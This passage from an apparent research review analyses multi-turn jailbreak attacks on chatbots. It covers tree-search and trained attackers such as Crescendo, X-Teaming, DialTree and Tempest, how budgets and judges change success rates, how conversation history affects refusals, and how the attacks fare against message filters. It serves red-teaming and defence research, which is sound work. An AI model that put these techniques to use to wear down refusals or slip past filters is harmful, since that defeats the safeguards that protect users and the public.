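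The result shows that UCT can help with as few as ten rollouts, but the size of the gain may not carry over to attacks on chatbots. A report-writing program looks for the best report it can find, and its scores vary widely, whereas an attack needs only one success, and its partial scores are a weak guide to finding it. The control also changes two things at once, because it selects at random and removes the reward. In an attack, a random search could still have the judge score every reply and stop at the first jailbreak.

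The closest test on conversations is the comparison of random and guided beam search described earlier, but it did not use UCT and its goal was not to find jailbreaks.

A fair test of UCT in a jailbreak attack would also need more requests than some of these studies used. Suppose random choice succeeds on 50% of requests and UCT on 60%. With 80 requests per version, as in BLUEPRINT's tests, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so a study would usually fail to detect the 10-point gain. With 200 requests per version, the standard error is about 5 points. Running both versions on the same requests would make the comparison more sensitive by removing variation in how difficult the requests are.

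### Five attacks under the same limits

The most careful comparison of multi-turn attacks so far doesn't include UCT, but it measures how much budgets and judges affect success rates. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, rebuilt five attacks as sets of interchangeable parts:

- a judge
- a strategy, which sets the general course of the conversation
- message generation, which writes each message
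- refinement, which rewrites a message that has failed
- flow control, which decides whether to continue, retry, go back or stop

The five attacks are Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker (formerly ActorAttack). They choose their next step based on refusals, similarity to the forbidden request, or the judge's latest score. The tests used 159 requests from HarmBench.

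Each attack ran under two budgets. The large budget kept the settings from the attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The small budget allowed 10 exchanges and also restricted how an attack could search, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts after a failure.

The researchers also counted successes in two ways. The first uses the attack's own judge. The second requires three judges to agree: the ones that came with Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, which give a yes or no, and one that scores harm from 1 to 5. These are the success rates on GPT-5, in per cent:

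| Attack | Own judge, 50 exchanges | Own judge, 10 exchanges | Three judges, 50 exchanges | Three judges, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Under the original conditions, Crescendo ranks last and Foot-in-the-Door ranks second. With the small budget and three judges, the two swap places, although the target and the requests are the same.

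The budget alone accounts for much of the change. With the smaller budget, X-Teaming's success rate falls by 24.8 points and Chain of Attack's by 35.2. Both rely on backtracking or restarting when a conversation fails, which is also how a tree search uses its budget. ActorBreaker loses more than half of its successes because it can no longer switch to another line of questioning. Crescendo's rate hardly changes on GPT-5 and rises by 5 points on GPT-4o. A smaller budget should not help an attack, so that rise probably shows roughly how much these rates vary by chance.

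UCT could do very little within the small budget. A full MUSE-A rollout takes ten calls to the target, including the probes, so the budget would run out before UCT could guide a second rollout. BLUEPRINT could complete two four-turn conversations and half of another. Even the large budget would allow only five full rollouts of MUSE-A or 12 of BLUEPRINT. A benchmark for UCT would need several budget levels to test whether UCT's advantage over random choice grows as it collects more results.

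### What counts as success depends on the judge

The choice of judge changed some success rates more than the budget did. On GPT-4o with the large budget, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 86.8% of requests according to its own judge, but on only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Chain of Attack's rate fell from 92.5% to 49.1%. The rates for Crescendo and X-Teaming, whose own judge was the stricter five-point one, fell by only 9.4 and 15.3 percentage points.

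Foot-in-the-Door's success rate may have dropped partly because its own judge had inflated it. The two yes-or-no judges usually gave similar rates, but on Foot-in-the-Door's conversations, Chain of Attack's judge counted fewer than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own. Zhang, Wei and colleagues suggest that judges built for one attack may overfit to it and inflate its success rate.

Requiring all three judges to agree can miss real jailbreaks. If each judge detects 90% of them and their errors are independent, all three agree on only 73% ($0.9^3$). The attacks also stopped searching once their own judges recorded a success, so a conversation that passed a lenient judge at turn three never reached turn five, where it might have passed all three. The three-judge rates with the large budget therefore understate what the attacks could have achieved if a strict judge had guided them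 from the start.

These results make comparisons between UCT attacks and their rivals harder to interpret. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* scores every attack with the same judge, which removes one source of difference, but each attack still has its own budget. BLUEPRINT also uses that judge to guide its search, so an attack designed around another judge would be at a disadvantage even if it were equally good at obtaining harmful content.

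### Messages matter more than control

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested which parts of an attack matter by starting with Crescendo and replacing its message generation with that of each of the other attacks in turn. They kept the best version, then did the same for refinement and finally for flow control. Message generation made the largest difference, and every replacement for Crescendo's did substantially worse. Refinement and flow control had moderate effects. This procedure tests only some of the possible combinations, so a part that works poorly with Crescendo might work well in another attack.

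The two best generators, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three attacks write their messages in advance and revise them only if something goes wrong. The researchers think responding to the target's replies may explain the difference. MUSE-A and BLUEPRINT also write each message during the conversation. DAMON splits messages without reading the target's replies, so it might gain more from a better way of writing messages than from a better search.

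In this scheme, UCT is mainly a form of flow control, though it also selects the strategy for the next message. Results for CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's message generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, give a rough idea of how much such control can contribute. With the budget held fixed, CrescendoX had a higher success rate than either attack on 19 of 21 targets. The average rates were about 71% for CrescendoX, 55% for Crescendo and 51% for X-Teaming.

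CrescendoX and Crescendo write messages in the same way, so the gap of about 16 points between them comes from refinement and flow control. CrescendoX did worse than Crescendo only on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by 6.3 and 3.1 points. CrescendoX and X-Teaming share the same refinement and flow control, so the gap of about 20 points between them comes from how they write messages. Control therefore matters, but the 16 points include the effect of rewriting failed messages, which UCT doesn't do. X-Teaming's flow control also follows the score of the five-point judge used to count successes, so some of the gain could come from satisfying that judge.

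Another experiment tested whether an attack needs a list of different strategies. X-Teaming's generator used a new strategy from a prepared pool in each run. Crescendo's generator used the same strategy every time, but randomness in the attacker model made its conversations differ. Both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and each could make up to 15 complete runs, skipping requests on which it had already succeeded. Crescendo's generator found most of its successes in the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly and ended with about as many.

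Repeated sampling from one strategy can thus rival a planned set of alternatives. A search tree also depends on its branches being different, but the experiment suggests that conversations that begin differently may converge as they approach the same forbidden request. The researchers measured the similarity of messages from separate runs, with higher scores meaning more alike. Against GPT-4o, X-Teaming's opening messages were more varied than Crescendo's (0.772 versus 0.811), but averaged over all turns, the two were nearly equal (0.809 and 0.815).

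For UCT, this could mean that choosing between actions A, B and C matters less than the size of the tree suggests. If the three branches lead to similar conversations by the fourth turn, their chances of success will also be similar, and UCT will gain little over random choice. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment compared complete runs and did not measure the branches of a UCT tree. A researcher could test it by measuring how much success rates differ between branches for the same request.

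### Keeping the best branches

Tempest searches a tree of conversations without UCT. At every turn, the attacker model writes several messages for each surviving conversation. A judge scores the replies from 0 to 10, and Tempest keeps the conversations with the highest totals. Tempest also collects partial answers from all branches and gives them to the attacker model to use in other branches. An AI system called Zochi designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and people checked the results and code.

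Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with up to five turns per conversation. Against GPT-4, it succeeded on 41% of requests with one branch and 97% with five. The five-branch version also made more calls to the target, so the comparison measures the combined effect of extra branches and extra calls.

Repetition could account for a large part of the increase. If every request had a 41% chance of success in each conversation, five independent conversations would succeed at least once for 93% of requests ($1-0.59^5$). Some requests are much harder than others, so repetition helps less than this. In the same study, GOAT, an attack that doesn't use a tree, succeeded on 46.6% of requests in one attempt and 87.9% in ten. If all requests had been equally difficult, ten attempts would have reached 99.8%. Tempest may therefore gain something from sharing partial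 answers or dropping weak branches, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects from repetition.

Zhou and Arel also report that Tempest needs fewer calls than its rivals, averaging 48.2 for each successful attack on GPT-4, against 60 for ten attempts with GOAT. But a tester would normally stop at the first success rather than make all ten attempts. GOAT succeeds on the first attempt 46.6% of the time, using six calls. Even if all the remaining requests took 60 calls, the average would be about 35. By this calculation, GOAT with early stopping would use fewer calls than Tempest, though it would succeed on fewer requests.

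Tempest drops weak branches permanently, whereas UCT can return to them. Dropping them saves calls when the early scores are reliable, but misses successful attacks when they are not. The published results don't show which rule is better, because Tempest and the UCT attacks used different targets, attacker models and judges.

### Searching during training

DialTree, the method in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025), uses a tree of conversations to train the attacker model, which is then tested without a search. The attacker was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had first learned from 397 example conversations. During training it attacked a much smaller Llama model.

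At each turn in DialTree, the attacker wrote four messages for every surviving conversation. The program removed badly formatted messages and conversations that had strayed from the goal, then kept a random selection if too many remained. A conversation that produced a jailbreak within five turns earned a reward of 1, and others earned 0. Training then made the attacker more likely to repeat choices from successful conversations and less likely to repeat those from unsuccessful ones. DialTree does not use the UCT formula or store a value for each node, because training updates the attacker model instead.

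In the main test, the trained attacker had one conversation of up to five turns for each of 200 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on an average of 81.5% of requests across 12 targets, including 71% on Claude Sonnet 4. The best rival, X-Teaming, averaged about 37%. A trained attacker can therefore match in one conversation the success rates that UCT attacks reach with many, even on targets that were not used in its training. This is consistent with MT-JailBench, which found that how the messages are written matters most.

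The size of the lead is less certain. X-Teaming's rate on GPT-4o was 48% in this study, compared with 71.7% in MT-JailBench under the small budget and its own judge. The request sets and settings differed, but the gap suggests that DialTree's rivals could have done better. The budgets are also hard to compare, because DialTree makes at most five calls to the target under test but has already held many conversations with another model. Counting only the test calls is reasonable if an attacker wants to avoid notice or pays for each call, but it understates the total amount of searching.

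In a separate ablation, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues isolated the tree's effect more cleanly by training one attacker on branching conversations and another on independent ones, with the same rules for removing bad messages. The tree raised the success rate by 9.8 points, averaged over three targets. Keeping the tree but dropping the removal rules lowered the success rate by 25 points. Training on branches from a shared history therefore helped, since the program could compare two messages sent at the same point, but filtering out useless conversations helped more. The training method chose at random which of the remaining branches to keep, so none of the 9.8-point gain came from choosing branches by their value.

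### A lenient and a strict count

AMT-X shows how much the success rate from a single judge can depend on the definition of success. Shen and colleagues use a checklist with three critical items: the harmful answer must be complete, contain real values instead of placeholders, and give details someone could act on. A reply that passes any one of them scores at least 7 out of 10, which counts as a success under the lenient definition. The strict definition requires all three. The team attacked six targets with seven requests each and repeated the test three times.

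| Run | Lenient success | Strict success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0% | 66.7% | 33.3 points |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% | 28.6 points |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% | 19.0 points |

The lenient rate is too close to its maximum to show which attacks are better. The run with the highest lenient rate also has the lowest strict rate. Because the strict rate varies, as noted earlier, small differences between attacks tested once on 42 cases are weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

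The team also stopped the attack early to test how much its later phases matter. With only the first two phases, learning about the target and testing its limits, the lenient rate was 28.6%. Adding the third phase raised it to 35.7%, and adding the fourth raised it to 97.6%, the same as in the full attack. The longer versions allowed different kinds of message as well as more turns, so the jump cannot be attributed to length alone. The strict rate was 71.4% with four phases and 78.6% with all five, a difference of three cases, which is well within the variation between identical runs.

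Even the strict rate depends on an imperfect jury of three language models that debate each reply and vote on the checklist. In a trial on 34 replies labelled by people, the jury flagged 19 of the 20 harmful ones but also 5 of the 14 harmless ones. That is a false-positive rate of 36%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16% to 61%. AMT-X normally allows three turns for its final phase, so the jury has several chances to flag a harmless reply in each attack.

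### Optimising against a judge

A search that scores more replies tends to gain more from the judge's errors. Suppose every reply deserves 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score among 10 replies will average about 0.45, among 30 about 0.50, and among 100 about 0.55. The highest score rises because a larger search finds replies that the judge overrated by more, even though all the replies are equally harmful.

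Judge errors can produce false successes in random search too, but a search that follows the scores can also direct more conversations to the branches where those errors occur. This can happen when errors are systematic, such as high scores for long, confident answers that contain nothing useful. Suppose branch A produces a real jailbreak in 5% of conversations, while branch B produces only harmless answers, 10% of which the judge marks as jailbreaks. If the search divides its conversations equally, two out of three recorded successes will be false. UCT is designed to favor branches with higher average reward, so if B also gets higher partial scores, the search might give it 80% of the conversations. Eight out of nine recorded successes would then be false.

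This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in AMT-X, where the jury that counts successes also helps decide which techniques to drop and when to enter the next phase. They describe the reported rates as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. Gemma 3 12B is also both a jury member and a target. BLUEPRINT runs the same risk because the judge that guides its search also counts the successes.

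Using a separate judge for the final count removes part of the problem. DialTree's training reward came from a small safety classifier, while GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, counted the successes. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues also had three people rate 132 replies from 30 conversations, and these ratings agreed substantially with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). The high success rate is therefore unlikely to come mainly from quirks of the training classifier. Two automated judges can still share a weakness, such as overrating detailed but incorrect answers.

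The choice of final judge would also affect a direct test of UCT against random choice. If the same judge guided the search and counted the successes, UCT could score higher by finding more of that judge's mistakes. The researcher would have to count jailbreaks with a judge that neither version had used, and have people check a sample of the results from both.

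## Paired tests of single-turn and multi-turn requests

A chatbot may refuse a harmful request sent alone but answer it late in a conversation. The usual explanation is that refusal training uses mostly single requests and does not cover conversations. Attack success rates cannot test this, because a multi-turn attack changes the wording of the request, the history and the number of tries at once. A paired test changes only the history. The tester sends the same message to the same target twice, once alone and once after earlier turns, and compares the replies.

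Paired tests directly show only whether refusals depend on the conversation history. People often confuse this with two other claims, that a conversation of several turns works better than the same number of separate attempts, and that showing either effect requires tree search. To compare conversations with separate attempts, a tester has to allow both the same number of calls to the target. To test whether tree search is needed, the tester has to compare the histories it finds with histories from a simpler method.

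### The same message after different histories

Zhang and colleagues ran a paired test on the five targets they had attacked with DAMON. They took the messages DAMON generated for HarmBench requests and sent them with no history, after a randomly chosen, unrelated dialogue, and after the original dialogue. Without history, the success rate fell substantially. An unrelated dialogue could raise it again, which surprised the researchers.

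The drop without history is hard to interpret because later messages in a conversation often rely on earlier ones. If a message asks about "the second of these" and the target has never seen the list, a confused, harmless reply counts as a failed attack even though the target did not refuse. The search also selected these messages because they worked after the original dialogue, which favours that condition. The unrelated dialogue avoids both problems because it supplies no missing information and the search did not choose it. It is therefore better evidence that the mere presence of earlier turns can weaken a refusal, but Zhang and colleagues plot the rates without stating them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

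Yan and colleagues avoided missing references by starting from four existing single-turn attacks, which rewrite a harmful request as one self-contained message. They placed dialogues generated by MUSE-A before these messages. The table shows the success rates in per cent, averaged over the four attacks.

| Target | HarmBench, no history | HarmBench, with history | JailbreakBench, no history | JailbreakBench, with history |
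|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3 | 47.3 | 27.3 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.1 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 83.5 | 50.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.9 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 |

The history raised the success rate in all 40 combinations of attack, target and benchmark. Averaged over the targets, the four attacks gained between 13.0 and 26.4 points on HarmBench and between 9.4 and 25.8 on JailbreakBench. Random variation in the replies can't explain this, because the targets in the MUSE tests generated their replies without random sampling.

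The number of tries may still have differed, because MUSE-A could have tried several dialogues for each request. Yan and colleagues also did not test unrelated dialogues, so their results do not separate the effect of relevant content from the effect of having any earlier turns.

### Histories that strengthen a refusal

Newer models give a less one-sided picture. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The 60 test questions each asked for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions. Models often decline such questions, but they are much milder than the requests in HarmBench. Jordan sent every question ten times after each of four histories:

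- nothing
- a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model answered
- a more extreme version of the same question, which the model was meant to refuse
- an equally extreme question on another topic, also meant to draw a refusal

Two judge models from other companies had to agree before a reply counted as compliance, and neither saw the history. The effect of a history is the average difference within each question,

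$$\Delta=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\left(\bar p_i^{\,\text{history}}-\bar p_i^{\,\text{none}}\right),$$

where $\bar p_i$ is the share of the ten replies to question $i$ that complied. Comparing each question with itself keeps differences in difficulty between questions from obscuring the effect.

The harmless question lowered compliance on every model (rates in per cent):

| Target | No history | After a harmless question |
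|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 |

The pooled estimate is a fall of 17.8 points. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with unrelated dialogues, but the experiments used different models, requests and histories. Together, the results show that earlier exchanges do not always weaken refusals.

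The effect of an earlier refusal varied even more. After the extreme version of the same question, compliance rose on four models by 13.7 to 36.5 points, fell on three by 15.5 to 23.0 points, and did not clearly change on the other two. The direction depended on model family, not size. All nine models complied less often after the extreme question on another topic than after the related one.

These results may not carry over to requests for harmful instructions. In a second test, Jordan used 399 pairs of a model and a benchmark prompt that the model sometimes refused. Many of these prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and no model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger version. Changing the kind of content requested made a much bigger difference. When Jordan changed 265 refused requests for usable content into requests for an explanation of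 the same topic, the models stopped refusing 263 of them.

An observational study also links early refusals to later ones. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations after five turns, but in only 6.64% of those that began with a refusal. About 29% of conversations began that way, which implies a success rate of roughly 74% for the rest. The paper attributes the gap to the refusal remaining in the conversation history. However, a request that is refused immediately is probably harder to get answered by any route, so some of the gap would exist even if the history had no effect. Jordan's experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same question under different histories, and the effect of an earlier refusal in that experiment had no consistent direction.

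Models also showed no general drop in refusals over longer interactions without a deliberate attack. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refused harmful tasks in a single turn and over many turns as agents using software tools. The two refusal rates differed by 6.3 points on average, with four models refusing more often over many turns and four in a single turn. The two set-ups also differed in prompt format and available tools, and the paper cautions that this is not a controlled comparison.

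The evidence that refusals depend on the conversation history is therefore strong, but the history can make a refusal more or less likely. An attacker needs a history that makes a particular target less likely to refuse, and an arbitrary conversation may make the target more cautious.

### More turns or more tries?

In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded on 86% of requests within five turns and on 35% with a single turn. *AutoAdv* attributes the difference to adapting each message to the target's replies and to a gradual weakening of the target's defences. But five turns also give an attacker five chances. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, slightly more than the five-turn attack achieved. If instead half the requests succeeded 70% of the time and the other half never did, the single-try rate would still be 35%, but five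 tries would reach only 50%. Separate single-turn retries could therefore have succeeded on anywhere from 35% to 88% of requests, and their actual success rate would be needed to show that the conversation itself helped.

MUSE-A's success rate also rose with the number of turns and levelled off between three and five. The same two explanations are possible here. MUSE-A sends the original request as a probe after every turn, so each extra turn gives the target more history and the attacker another try at the request.

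*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attack conversations, has a different confound. It compared these conversations with single-turn attacks on the same harmful goals and found that the conversations exposed more failures. However, a separate program wrote the single-turn attacks, so the gap could come from weaker writing as well as from the missing turns.

A fair test would match the budgets, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues did for whole attacks. It would compare a single five-turn conversation with five separate one-turn conversations, using the same attacker model, requests and judge. The attacker model should also see its earlier failures in the separate conversations, since otherwise the multi-turn version would have more information as well as more history. None of the tests described here meets all of these conditions.

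Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, come closer by training the same small attacker model in two ways. One version learned to write a single message, and the other learned to write two, with the target's reply in between. Training rewarded each version for success against the target it would face in the test. The table gives the percentage of 574 harmful goals from AdvBench on which each version succeeded.

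| Target | One message | Two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.0 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89.1 | 28.3 |
| Average | 76.8 | 35.0 |

The extra turn brought no clear benefit on Mistral and coincided with a large loss on the other four targets. An ideal attacker with two messages could open with the best single message and would rarely do worse than an attacker with one, so the loss doesn't mean that the targets were safer in a two-turn conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that training is harder with more turns, because it is unclear which message led to a success, and that the attacker model may initially tend toward direct approaches.

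The extra turn helped more with other kinds of failure. The two-message version was better at making the model retract a correct answer on three of the five targets, and better at making it ignore a preference the user had stated earlier on all five. A model can only forget a preference during a conversation, whereas a user can ask for something harmful in one message.

### Human conversations in a single message

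Some of the best-known evidence for multi-turn weaknesses came from human testers in 2024. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues gathered from dozens of professional red-teaming sessions. The testers reached a success rate of 70.4% against a defended model on which several automated single-turn attacks scored 0%. But people held the conversations and programs wrote the single messages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of multiple turns from the effect of using human testers. Skilled testers might also have done better than the programs with one message.

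Ha and colleagues tested whether the turns themselves were necessary. They took the human testers' messages from each conversation, left out the target's replies, and combined the messages into one in three different formats. They then compared the results with those of the original conversations (rates in per cent):

| Target | Original conversation | Average of three formats | Best of three formats |
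|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 61.6 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 86.4 | 95.5 |

With one format per request, the single message does better than the conversation on two targets and worse on the other two, and the averages are nearly equal, at 78.5% for the single message and 76.8% for the conversation. The paper emphasises the last column, where the single message does better on every target, but there the single-message attack gets three tries and the conversation gets one.

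The comparison also depends on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. These rates include any reply that scores at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only replies that score 1 count, the original conversations average 25.2% and the single messages 20.3%. Conversations may therefore draw more complete answers even when they are no better at getting past the initial refusal.

The experiment shows that an attack can often work as a single message if that message contains most of the same text. The conversations may still have been useful, because the testers may have needed the target's replies to work out what to write. The single messages also surrounded each request with a lot of other text, so they differ from the plain requests that refusal training mostly covers.

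### When jailbreaks happen in a conversation

If repeated turns weaken a target's resistance, jailbreaks should tend to come late in a conversation. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) recorded when jailbreaks occurred in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, with five harmful goals and three targets: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three judge models scored every reply from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two of them scored it 4 or higher.

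Four of the 15 conversations produced a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. In the failed conversations, scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. The targets' resistance became firmer instead of gradually eroding.

There were too few conversations to support firm conclusions. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 52% for the overall success rate, and about 30% to 95% for the share of jailbreaks that come in the first round. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the targets shared the same five goals and each goal had only one conversation per target. A second run could rank the targets differently or show a different pattern over time.

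There is also a selection effect, because conversations continue past the first round only if the request has already failed once, so they contain the harder cases. One of the 12 remaining conversations later succeeded, but a fresh first message might have succeeded in some of them too.

The attacker model was also poorly prepared for long conversations because Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-turn examples. In trial runs of more than about 15 turns, it drifted off task and exchanged pleasantries with the target. Even with a ten-round limit and instructions to stay on task, it declined to write a message three times. A stronger multi-turn attacker might have succeeded more often in later rounds. ADVERSA is therefore weak evidence against gradual erosion, but it shows why a study should report the round in which each jailbreak occurred, since a multi-turn attack that usually succeeds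 with its first message provides little evidence about the effect of later turns.

The evidence is mixed, and it does not prove that several turns beat an equal number of retries for jailbreaks in general. The results in AutoAdv and MultiBreak favour conversations, but neither paper includes the controls that would rule out extra tries or better messages as the explanation. Huang and colleagues found single messages more effective for jailbreaks, though probably because their attacker model learned single-message attacks more easily.

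### Is a tree search necessary?

Showing that refusals depend on the conversation history doesn't require a tree search. Jordan wrote the histories in advance and sent the same ones to every model, and the human testers of 2024 also worked without a search program. Comparing turns with retries doesn't require a search either, and using one can make the comparison harder because it adds more attempts.

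UCT might still find better histories than simpler methods. The DAMON and MUSE experiments used histories from a UCT search, but neither compared them with histories from a random search with the same budget. A suitable paired test would precede the same request with three dialogues of equal length: one found by UCT, one found by choosing randomly among the same actions, and one on an unrelated subject. The unrelated dialogue would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

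### Why refusals might weaken

Zhang and colleagues believe the problem arises because general training prepares a model to understand many kinds of input, while safety training mostly uses clear, well-structured requests. The model can then follow a request in a form that its safety training never covered. They do not test this explanation.

This explanation fits the results better in a broad version, in which safety training covers short, explicit requests and refusals become less reliable when a request comes with a lot of other text, whether or not that text is divided into turns. In a narrower version, refusals fail because the request is divided into turns and safety examples contain few conversations. Ha and colleagues' results count against the narrower version, since condensing each conversation into one message did not generally restore the refusals. Testing either version properly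 means training the same model with and without whole conversations.

Work on "circuit breakers", a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content, gives indirect support for a training gap. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) attacked two versions of Llama-3-8B with an automated form of Crescendo, which escalates gradually from harmless questions. Over 20 attempts at each of ten goals, the attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had cut the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. The protection seems to carry over poorly to conversations, but each Crescendo attempt could use up to ten turns and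 go back up to ten times, and the automated judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

Another explanation is that safety behaviour is concentrated in the opening words of a reply, a 2024 finding that Jordan cites in a review of earlier work. If training mainly makes a model likely to open with a refusal, a model that begins to help has little to stop it from continuing.

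A small change in the opening could then have a large effect. Suppose a target gives harmful content in 1% of replies that open with a refusal and 80% of replies that open helpfully. If 99% of replies open with a refusal, about 2% of all replies are harmful. If the conversation history lowers that share to 70%, about 25% are harmful. A run of cooperative answers could plausibly make refusal openings less likely, since the model tends to continue in the same manner. But none of these paired tests measured the probability of a refusal opening after different histories, so this effect of conversation history is still a hypothesis.

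Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside the model, using five successful Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied only $k$, the number of most recent turns included with it. They recorded the model's activations for each version. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless single-turn examples then labelled each part of the reply. It was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples.

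As the researchers included more earlier turns (a larger $k$), the classifier labelled a smaller share of the same reply as harmful. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused the largest drop. With the full conversation included, the model's activations for the harmful reply looked more like those for harmless content. When the researchers replaced the conversation with an explicit request for the same content, the share labelled harmful rose sharply.

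They also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message. The activations hardly changed and the attack generally still worked, so presenting the earlier replies as the model's own made almost no difference. Hiding the content of those replies from the model raised the harmful share in some conversations and had little effect in others. Like the results of Ha and colleagues, these suggest that the text matters more than its division into turns.

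The study is small and covers only one attack on two closely related models. It includes no failed attacks, so it can't show whether the activations shift less when the target refuses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier, which was trained on single-turn examples, may respond to some other difference between those examples and long conversations. They also didn't change the activations directly to see whether the refusal returned, so the shift could accompany compliance without causing it.

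*ALTSTEER* (2026) found a much smaller change with a shorter history. Its method for turning blunt refusals into constructive replies uses a detector of the model's internal refusal signal, which reads the activations at the end of the input, just before the model starts its reply. The detector fired on 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and still fired on 89.5% of those that followed one harmless, related question and its answer.

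The two findings are compatible. In the ALTSTEER test, the harmful request was still explicit after the harmless exchange. In a Crescendo conversation, the last message often looks harmless, and only the earlier turns reveal what it is asking for. Spreading the harmful purpose across a conversation may therefore weaken refusals more than the conversation's length does, because no single message resembles the requests that developers trained the model to refuse.

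## Experiments with filters and multi-turn safety training

If refusals fail because no single message in a conversation looks harmful, a filter that checks one message at a time should fail for the same reason. A filter that reads the whole conversation should do better, and so should a model trained on whole conversations. Researchers have tested all three defences, and most measured how many attacks still succeed, while fewer measured how many harmless requests the defence refuses.

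### Filters that check single messages

DAMON and BLUEPRINT have both faced three common filters. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, such as strings of random characters. A rewording filter has a language model paraphrase each message before the target reads it. A moderation filter uses a classifier to block harmful text. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

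| Filter | DAMON, average of five targets | BLUEPRINT, GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 70.0 |
| Perplexity | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| Rewording | 71.0 | 76.8 |
| Moderation | 85.8 | 67.5 |

Rewording was the only filter that made a large difference to DAMON, and its effect ranged from 6 points on GPT-4o to 24 on Llama-3-8B. The moderation filter had almost no effect.

BLUEPRINT's success rate rose by 6.8 points with rewording, but this is weak evidence that rewording backfires. Without any filter, the same attack succeeded on 70.0% of requests in this test and 75.0% in the main one, a difference almost as large. The rates of 70.5% and 76.8% are impossible with 80 requests, which suggests that some of the tests left a few out. The moderation filter blocked six messages and lowered the rate by the equivalent of two requests. The perplexity filter blocked nothing, because the messages scored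 between 17 and 80, below its threshold of about 175. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* concludes that defences should track how a conversation develops, especially after a refusal.

### Filters that read the whole conversation

Suppose a filter gives each message in a conversation a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Five messages that score 0.2 each will all pass, even if together they enable harm. Five unrelated, harmless questions could get the same scores, so the filter has to read the messages together to distinguish the two conversations. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) reviews one system that does this, TurnGate, which reads the history along with the reply the chatbot is about to give and blocks the earliest turn that would enable harm.

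False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. A filter that rechecks the whole conversation after every turn can also raise a false alarm each time, but its errors will be less independent because it checks mostly the same text.

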